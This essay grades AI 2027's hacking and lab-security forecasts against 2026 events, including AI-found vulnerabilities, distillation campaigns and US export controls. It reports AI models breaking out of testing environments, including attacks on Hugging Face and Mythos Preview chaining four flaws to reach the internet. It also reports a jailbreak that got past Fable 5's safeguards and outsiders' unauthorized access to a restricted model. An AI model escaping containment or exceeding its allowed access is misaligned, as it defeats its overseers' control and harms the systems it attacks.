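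By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) reports that AI also found many flaws in the software built into connected devices, including some in critical infrastructure. Owners often leave such devices without updates for years, so these flaws are harder to fix than to find.

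Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. With twice as many flaws recorded, that comes to about 1,400 exploited flaws for 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The steady share is still reassuring in one way, because a wave of automated attacks might have pushed it up.

Even that doubling is hard to interpret. A flaw recorded in November has had little time to attract attackers, so the figure for 2026 may rise. An exploited flaw also counts once whether it leads to one break-in or ten thousand. Defenders report most of the flaws they find, while a spy agency keeps a good zero-day secret. The flaw counts are therefore much better evidence that AI is finding weaknesses than that it is causing more harm.

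A delay between ability and damage would not be surprising, because the best models of 2026 were released to the public with safeguards or only to vetted users, and downloadable models were some months behind. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, criminals could start running a model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines between March and June 2027, where no provider could refuse their requests or read their prompts.

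### What "superior to human hackers" would require

*AI 2027* describes Agent-2 in February 2027 as a little worse than the best human hackers, and Agent-4 as superhuman at hacking by September. It gives no test for either level. A reasonable test for superhuman ability would be whether the AI does better than a top human team, at no greater cost, on most of the jobs such teams do, including those where someone is trying to stop them.

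| Part of the job | Best evidence by December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in well-tested software | Mythos Preview's decades-old zero-days | No timed contest with people |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | 181 successes against Firefox | No Elite challenge solved |
| Moving through a hardened network | 12 of 12 on Zero Energy | The first break-in |
| Reaching industrial equipment | 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower | Hardened or defended sites |
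| Evading an alert security team | Real campaigns that people directed | Any controlled test |

The case is strong for finding flaws. People had years to find the mistakes in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and the model found them for the price of a used car. A top team might have found them too if someone had paid it to read every file, but nobody did, and a large part of the model's advantage is that it is cheap enough to search everything.

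The case is much weaker for whole operations. Hacking a live target is partly a contest against people who notice odd behaviour and cut off the intruder's access. The best human intruders are good at waiting and at looking like ordinary employees, but none of the 2026 range tests rewarded either skill. A model trained and tested where alarms have no consequences might be easy to detect, or it might learn stealth quite quickly once someone penalised it for setting off alarms.

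The description of Agent-2 fits GPT-6.2 Astra fairly well, as far as anyone can tell. It's plainly better than the best people at some things, probably worse at others, and available in as many copies as its owner can afford to run. To be "superhuman" in the story's sense for Agent-4, a model would need to win on defended networks and on targets as hard as Irregular's Elite challenges. AISI plans to separate breaking in from moving around inside in the next version of Zero Energy, and said in April that it would build ranges with real-time incident response.

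## Lab security, weight theft and government action up to December 2026

No theft of model weights from a leading American AI company had become public by early December 2026. That is consistent with *AI 2027*, in which China does not steal weights until February 2027. The lack of public cases counts more against lab insiders' claim to Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights, since years of regular theft would have given many chances for one case to come out. The two years in which Aschenbrenner expected key training methods to leak ended in June 2026, also without a confirmed case.

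The absence of a reported theft is stronger evidence that none happened if thefts usually become public. Suppose someone initially put the chance that a state would steal a leading model by the end of 2026 at 20 percent. Seeing no report by then should lower that estimate to 16 percent if one theft in four becomes public, or to 6 percent if three in four do. The lower rate of disclosure seems closer to the truth, because the company has to notice the theft and then somebody has to disclose it.

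### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

A few people gained access to a restricted model in 2026, apparently without needing much skill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected companies. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but still had access when the story came out.

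Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorized users had accessed its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. So the users could send prompts to the model, but nothing suggests that they accessed its weights.

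As in the 2025 espionage campaign, the group used the model without getting past the defences that RAND's levels measure. Anthropic wanted outside defenders to use Mythos Preview, and each partner's staff, suppliers and passwords added possible ways to reach the model.

The case became public when someone who knew about the group showed documents to a reporter, two weeks after the access began. Anthropic may not have noticed the access before then, and a spy agency would have kept the same access secret.

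### Copying a model through its answers

American companies complained much more in 2026 about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but they object when a competitor does it against their terms of use.

In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. The most detailed complaint was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba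 illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Faster progress towards Mythos Preview's abilities |

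Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. This produces worked solutions that another model can be trained to imitate. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

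Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over the 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer might easily send, so looking at one account at a time would miss the campaign. Anthropic looks for the same narrow kind of request arriving thousands of times from accounts that share payment methods or timing. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

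Anthropic has commercial reasons to accuse its competitors, and it favours the chip export controls that these accusations support. But the American government made the same charge. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies in the table, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

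The advisory is less reliable on details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models. Several companies made the general accusation from their own records, so the mistake doesn't undermine it, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists.

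### How far copying can replace theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas someone who distils it gets only answers, mostly about the skills they asked for. They still need chips to train a model on those answers. Export law also treats the two differently, since American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026).

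A large advantage of distillation is that nobody has to smuggle out a huge file. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, so 1,000 tokens per exchange is a reasonable guess. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would then contain about 29 billion tokens, or 115 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. That is less than 5 percent the size of the Agent-2 file. The text would also leave through the connection that serves paying customers, where OpenBrain's limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop it.

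Copying a model this way is also cheap. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, running the model for those exchanges would cost about $144,000. At ten times that price it would cost $1.4 million, compared with the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost. The copier also has to pay for its own training. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data.

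They also say distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. Anthropic's numbers support that claim much better for Alibaba than for DeepSeek. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 150 million tokens, which can't explain much of a leading model's ability. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI and others, and a small number of well-chosen reasoning examples can help a model a lot. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that Chinese engineers contributed little.

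The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, told Congress in June that copying a model by distillation passes on its abilities but not its protections against misuse. If the copier then publishes the copy's weights, criminals can use those abilities without any company monitoring them. This could help hackers about as much as the theft of a somewhat weaker model would.

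Distillation only works on a model the copier can query. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about four months behind on a combined measure of test scores. Mythos Preview was four months old by then, but the group didn't think any Chinese model matched it. Chinese companies may have fallen further behind on this model because Anthropic had kept it from the public. The combined measure may also understate the American lead, so the gap is only weak evidence that withholding the model slowed them.

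Holding a model back delays copying only until the company sells a similar one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, and three months later the agencies said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of the model's output to train Kimi-K3.

### Security levels at the real companies

*Security* (Thiergart, 2025) gave a rare outside rating of lab security in May 2025. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry working out how to reach RAND's highest security level. Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while a few had begun some level 4 work and others were much further behind. Some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. The estimate agrees fairly well with Dean's supplement, which had OpenBrain at level 2 at the end of 2025. Both are informed guesses, because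 the companies don't publish their levels.

Dean expected security for model weights to be at level 3 on RAND's scale at the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve that rating, since neither was yet secure against current AI agents. It added that it was unclear how to count agents on the scale, and that their security might be better for weights alone.

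The events of July explain the harsh judgement. On July 16, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

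Counting agents against the rating is reasonable, since RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders and Thiergart had already argued that companies should treat their models as a new kind of insider. But a company that fails to stop an agent from breaking out of a test might still be able to prevent terabytes of weights from being copied out of a guarded data centre. Whether agents count makes little difference to the risk of theft by China, because a company at level 3 can't reliably stop a leading state anyway.

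The path to level 5 looks slower than in the story. The task force wanted American labs to have the option of level 5 within three years, by mid-2028, while OpenBrain reaches it in December 2027. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one to two years but saw large obstacles. Government security clearances take too long for AI companies, and many of their technical staff aren't American citizens. Strictly dividing up information would slow research, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

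In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, computing power for government tests, and work on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation. Only the shared standard could do much about weight theft, because the other commitments mainly concern what customers do with a model after its release.

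### The export controls of June 2026

Those commitments followed the American government's most drastic action on AI hacking so far. As Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the President signed an executive order on June 2 that told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. Companies could choose to show the government a model before releasing it. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners.

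On June 12, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered customers abroad as well as what Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

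Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which described a copy of the letter. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two reasons are connected, because if the safeguards failed, a foreign spy would have the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

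The jailbreak looks like a poor reason for such a severe order. Anthropic tested several older models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. The company was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government may have known more than it disclosed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that it had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

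Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This conflict makes it harder to tell how much of the order was about hacking.

Its legal basis was also doubtful. Export-control experts told Reuters that customers use AI models remotely, so nobody exports them, and that the rules don't cover remote access. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the department what legal authority it had and what facts supported the claimed military-intelligence risk.

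Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on July 1. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", and Kessler gave that view some support when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that didn't cooperate.

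### Governments in the story and in 2026

| | *AI 2027* | Real events |
|---|---|---|
| American officials act on AI hacking | February 2027 | June 2026 |
| What prompts them | A private demonstration of Agent-2 | A way around a public model's safeguards |
| Main American measure | Security rules in OpenBrain's defence contract | Licences for foreign users |
| How China gains American abilities | Stolen weights | Alleged copying through fraudulent accounts |
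| American response to China | Cyberattacks on DeepCent | Public accusations |
| Chinese AI work | One project around DeepCent | Separate companies |

The scenario correctly predicted that hacking would be the AI ability that made American officials step in, though they did so eight months earlier than it forecast. In the story, officials see Agent-2 as a weapon they must protect from theft, whereas the real officials worried about foreigners using a commercial product. Their order did nothing to make the weights harder to steal. The ban on foreign employees might have removed some potential spies, but it lasted only 18 days, and keeping it would have seriously harmed a company that depends on foreign researchers.

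The government was much gentler with the Chinese companies. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee had judged the company a national security risk. By July the department hadn't added anyone to that blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The conflict was much milder than in the scenario, where the two countries attack each other's data centres and move forces towards Taiwan.

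*AI 2027* also has the Chinese government start taking AI seriously in mid-2026, combine its companies' research around DeepCent and concentrate their chips. Its authors conceded in August 2026 that this didn't seem to have happened. They wrote that they aren't experts on China but would probably have heard. They still thought 12 percent was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

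The distillation campaigns also suggest that there was no centralised project. Six companies each collected answers from American models, often the same ones, whereas a centralised project would presumably have collected them once and shared them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say only that the government probably knew about the campaigns, not that it ordered them.

China could still steal a model without first merging companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it would gain less from the theft. In the scenario, the stolen Agent-2 goes straight to a project that has most of the country's best researchers and a large share of its chips. In the real China of 2026, the intelligence agencies would have to choose one company or give the model to several competitors. Each company would have only part of the chips, and each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

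## How the forecasts have been graded and revised

Several people have graded *AI 2027*, including its authors. Most looked at its general pace and gave hacking only a sentence or two. Their verdicts on hacking depend on which sentence of the story they compared with events. The authors changed their AGI dates several times during 2026. Those changes are relevant to hacking because Dean derived the later hacking dates from the same forecast of AI research.

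### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the speed predicted in their scenario. They call the ratio of actual to predicted speed the pace of progress, so a value of 1 means on schedule.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within categories and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions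 were about computing power, which they consider less central than what models can do. Their reason is sensible, but the grade changes by almost 20 points depending on the weights.

The same grading covered the forecast that Agent-1 would be a good hacker. The AI Futures Project wrote that AI's help to human hackers seemed very strong, but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". This was fair in February, when the best-known case was still the GTG-1002 campaign, in which people approved each major step, but two months later Mythos Preview was finding zero-days by itself.

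By July the authors had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and averaging method. They had dropped some old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from leaving out an early miss. They criticised the story's account of China and of lab security but gave no new verdict on hacking.

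The story sets Agent-2's demonstration to officials in February 2027, 22 months after the story came out in April 2025. At 65 percent of the predicted speed, those 22 months become 34, and the date moves to February 2028. At 75 percent it moves to September 2027, and at 90 percent to April 2027. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the authors' grade of 65 percent therefore implied that a model like Agent-2 was almost two years away.

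### Grades from outside

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave *AI 2027* a more favorable early grade, finding that everything the story had timed for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. A one-month delay over the six months after publication means that events moved at about 83 percent of the forecast pace.

The research group Epoch AI graded a different set of forecasts, from an AI Digest survey about AI in 2025. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X. The participants' median forecast for the best Cybench score was 62 percent, but the result was 82 percent, the biggest miss among the survey's five tests. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Dean's forecast of 80 percent was much closer, though he published it in April 2025 and had more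 evidence. The survey participants were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems.

In April 2026, a reader with no connection to the *AI 2027* team published a tracker of 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents collected the evidence, and the reader approved each status change.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
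| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 51 percent of the total. That share rises to 61 percent if you leave out the predictions nobody can test yet, and to 87 percent if you also leave out the "emerging" ones.

The tracker's author matched Mythos Preview's zero-days to Agent-2 and concluded that they had come about a year early. The post cited FutureSearch's retrospective as making the same comparison, but FutureSearch matched the model's hacking skill, and the way this skill grew out of coding, to the sentence about Agent-1. It matched Anthropic's decision to withhold the model to the passage about Agent-2.

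FutureSearch also considered whether Mythos Preview could survive and copy itself, as Agent-2 might have done. Researchers had told the model to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it chained four flaws, got onto the internet and emailed a researcher. FutureSearch still judged that the model hadn't reached Agent-2's level. The retrospective also cited an estimate by Anthropic's Logan Graham that competitors might need 6 to 18 months to develop similar abilities, but GPT-5.5 had them after about three weeks.

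### Early or late

Mythos Preview came out 12 months after *AI 2027*, and whether it was ahead of schedule depends on which of the scenario's models it corresponds to. If it corresponds to Agent-2 in February 2027, hacking ability advanced 22 months through the scenario in 12 months, 1.8 times the forecast pace. If it corresponds to Agent-1, and "late 2025" means December, hacking ability advanced only 8 months, 0.67 times the forecast pace, which is as slow as the authors' overall grade would suggest.

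AI models reached Agent-1's level of hacking ability roughly on time, unless "good hacker" means finding zero-days without help. The forecast looks late if Mythos Preview is counted as the first good hacker, but an earlier model probably qualifies. GTG-1002 was using Claude for real intrusions in September 2025, and the best Cybench score reached 82 percent that November.

The early reading also has a problem, because the story describes hacking ability in general. Its officials consider Agent-2 only a little worse than the best human hackers. Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws, but in April it completed its attack on a small, undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra fits the description better. If it counts as the first match, hacking reached the forecast level in December 2026, about two months early, which is a pace of 1.1.

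| Claim in the story | Story's date | Best match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 is a good hacker | Late 2025 | Claude in GTG-1002; 82% on Cybench | On time |
| OpenBrain withholds a dangerous model | January 2027 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nine months early |
| Agent-2 could survive and copy itself | January 2027 | No clear match | Open |
| Agent-2 is a little worse than the best hackers | February 2027 | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Two months early |
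| Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker | September 2027 | None | Open |

"On schedule or slightly ahead" is a more accurate grade for hacking than "a year early." The only very early result concerns Anthropic's decision about a release, which the company might have made about a weaker or stronger model.

### What a fair rule would look like

A grader could have avoided most of this by writing a grading rule in April 2025. The rule would list every dated sentence about hacking and count all of them, so that nobody could choose later which ones to count. For each sentence, it would set a test, a pass mark and the months that count as on time. It would also specify whether unreleased models count.

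The test for Agent-2 might use a hardened network that the model hasn't seen before, defended by a live security team. The model would pass if it took control of the network in at least half of its attempts, at a lower cost than a top human team. The forecast event would be dated to the month when a model first passed. No test published by December 2026 meets this standard, so the forecast would still be unresolved.

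The AI Digest's survey shows that fixing the questions in advance helps but doesn't remove every problem. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. Epoch AI also corrected one test result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis.

The rule should also give more weight to what the authors meant to claim. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as timing and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. They didn't move the whole story back by a year or two because it would have taken too much work. The order of events and the idea that coding skill brings hacking skill therefore deserve more weight than any particular month.

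### Scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

The published scorecards for Aschenbrenner's essay mostly omit his claims about security. One from June 2025 checked his growth rates for computing power and algorithms. Another, from March 2026, covered the whole essay, with Claude doing most of the analysis. After readers objected that this scorecard neglected China, its author added a section on chips, algorithms, open models and strategy.

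A third scorecard came out in mid-2026, just as the 24 months in which Aschenbrenner predicted key secrets would leak were ending. It rates three of its eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, but it doesn't include the leak.

The scorecard marks as wrong the prediction that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead. It cites Chinese models that anyone can download and that are only three to six months behind the best private ones. It argues that when such models are available, locking down the labs delays a rival by months but can't keep the technology from them.

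This grade doesn't show whether secrets leaked. If China had stolen the key methods, its models would also have caught up, and the leak Aschenbrenner predicted would have made him wrong about the lead. In the discussion of the March scorecard, one reader counted the absence of a known state theft against him. Another replied that it wasn't obvious we should have enough evidence about espionage by now. The second reader has the better argument, because such thefts rarely become public.

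### Hacking and the speed of AI research

The tracker's author saw a pattern across the 53 results, with risks arriving before the capabilities that should have produced them. The main examples were Mythos Preview for the early risks and the slow rise in SWE-bench scores for the late capabilities.

Only three predictions were ahead and four behind, which is little support for this pattern. Finding zero-days is also itself a capability. A more precise claim is that hacking got ahead of AI's contribution to AI research, which would matter a great deal for Dean's 2027 figures.

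This version looks right for the first half of 2026, when AI hacking was on time or early but AI's speed-up of research was months behind. AI 2027 has AI speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project thought the real speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for April 2025, when the story starts.

One possible explanation is that AI is easier to train at hacking because a computer can check whether an attack worked. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, supports this for software in general. The group forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software jobs that take people years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. But clear feedback probably isn't the whole explanation,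 because RE-Bench also gives clear scores and AI did no better on it than forecasters expected.

Failed attempts also matter much less in hacking than in research. One good run out of about a thousand was enough to find the old OpenBSD flaw. A researcher whose assistant is wrong that often has to check everything it does. Redwood Research expected AI to manage jobs that take years at 50 percent reliability, but only jobs that take hours or days at 90 percent, so an activity that can use rare successes should benefit first. This seems the most convincing explanation for the results of Mythos Preview, which did best at work where a failed attempt matters little.

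A third explanation is that coding is only part of research. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. In an invented example where coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of research, doubling its speed saves 20 hours, so research goes only 1.25 times as fast. The shortage of chips also slows research more than it slows hacking.

Some of the lag may exist only in the measurements. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the shortfall to lowering its estimate for early 2025. A controlled trial by METR had found that early-2025 tools made experienced developers slower, whereas company surveys reported large gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for research are also becoming harder to measure. Testers can measure a new model's hacking ability within days,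 but its effect on research shows up only after staff have worked with it for a while.

### The gap closes in November

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence based on unusual access to the company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

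From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which they consider five months ahead of the story.

A simpler conversion gives a smaller lead. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all progress to added computing power, and its multiplier covers only the other half, algorithmic progress. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. In the story, the multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 during January. By this method, Anthropic was about three months ahead of the story in October.

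METR's estimate is also uncertain. It puts the figure at 1.9 times the old rate but wouldn't be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. When it includes every developer's models, it gets 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. At 1.4, with the same 80 percent due to AI, the multiplier would be about 1.6 and research would still be behind the story. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

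If METR's main figure is right, hacking was ahead of research for less than a year before research caught up. This favours the explanations based on delay and measurement over a lasting bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. So Dean's assumption that hacking and research rise together may still hold over a year or two, even though it failed over a few months.

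### Whether hacking or biology came first

Scott Alexander had expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did, but AI companies worried about biological risks first. In 2025, OpenAI raised its rating for biological risk to High, and Anthropic adopted its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because of similar concerns. OpenAI's rating for hacking rose only from low to medium that year. According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster in the AI Digest's survey had put the chance of the biology increase at 30 percent, compared with 60 percent for hacking.

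But Alexander was writing about fear and political pressure, and hacking did provoke those first. The American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 because they could help foreign hackers, and it took no comparable step over biology. By November the worry had spread well beyond AI companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) talked to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security for *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, and all of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The hedge fund Bridgewater was managing money on the assumption that an economically destabilising attack had a one-in-three chance of happening within a year.

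These interviews show that people were alarmed about hacking, but the column was about cyberattacks, so we can't conclude that biology worried them less. VandeHei and Allen write that the White House and Congress paid little attention to imminent cyber risks until November. That's hard to reconcile with the June order, unless they mean attacks on banks, power and water.

Alexander's ordering holds for public alarm but not for companies' precautions, probably because the two dangers work differently. A company can't wait for a biological attack before it adds safeguards, because the first one could kill a great many people. Hacking causes smaller harms all the time, so the public has more to react to.

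### The revised dates

In 2025 the authors moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them much earlier. They also changed the milestones they forecast, which makes the dates harder to compare. An Automated Coder is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors now define AGI as "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which at least matches the top human experts at virtually every mental task.

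| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

In January, newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026) explained why the dates had since moved earlier. The length of coding task that AI could handle was doubling about every four months, faster than Kokotajlo had assumed. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of work to one. The medians for AGI also moved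 about a year and a half earlier, and the August update moved them slightly earlier again.

The November change was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027 and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both statements assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause wouldn't prove them wrong.

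Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them most. Their several methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Such a large surprise is a good reason both to change the forecast and to distrust the model behind the new one.

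None of these updates seems to include a revised date for AI hacking or the theft of weights. The November update comes closest. It warns that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights, but it doesn't predict when a theft would happen.

The revisions imply widely different dates for AI hacking ability. Dean forecasts a 400-hour hacking horizon for August 2027. At the 75 percent pace of July 2026, it would arrive in May 2028, but with a five-month lead over the scenario, it would arrive in March 2027. The test results of December 2026 are not enough to choose between these dates. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra already has a 24-hour horizon, growth at Dean's 2026 rate of sixfold a year would bring it to 400 hours only around July 2028. The March date requires AI research to speed up growth in hacking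 ability far beyond that rate within a few months.
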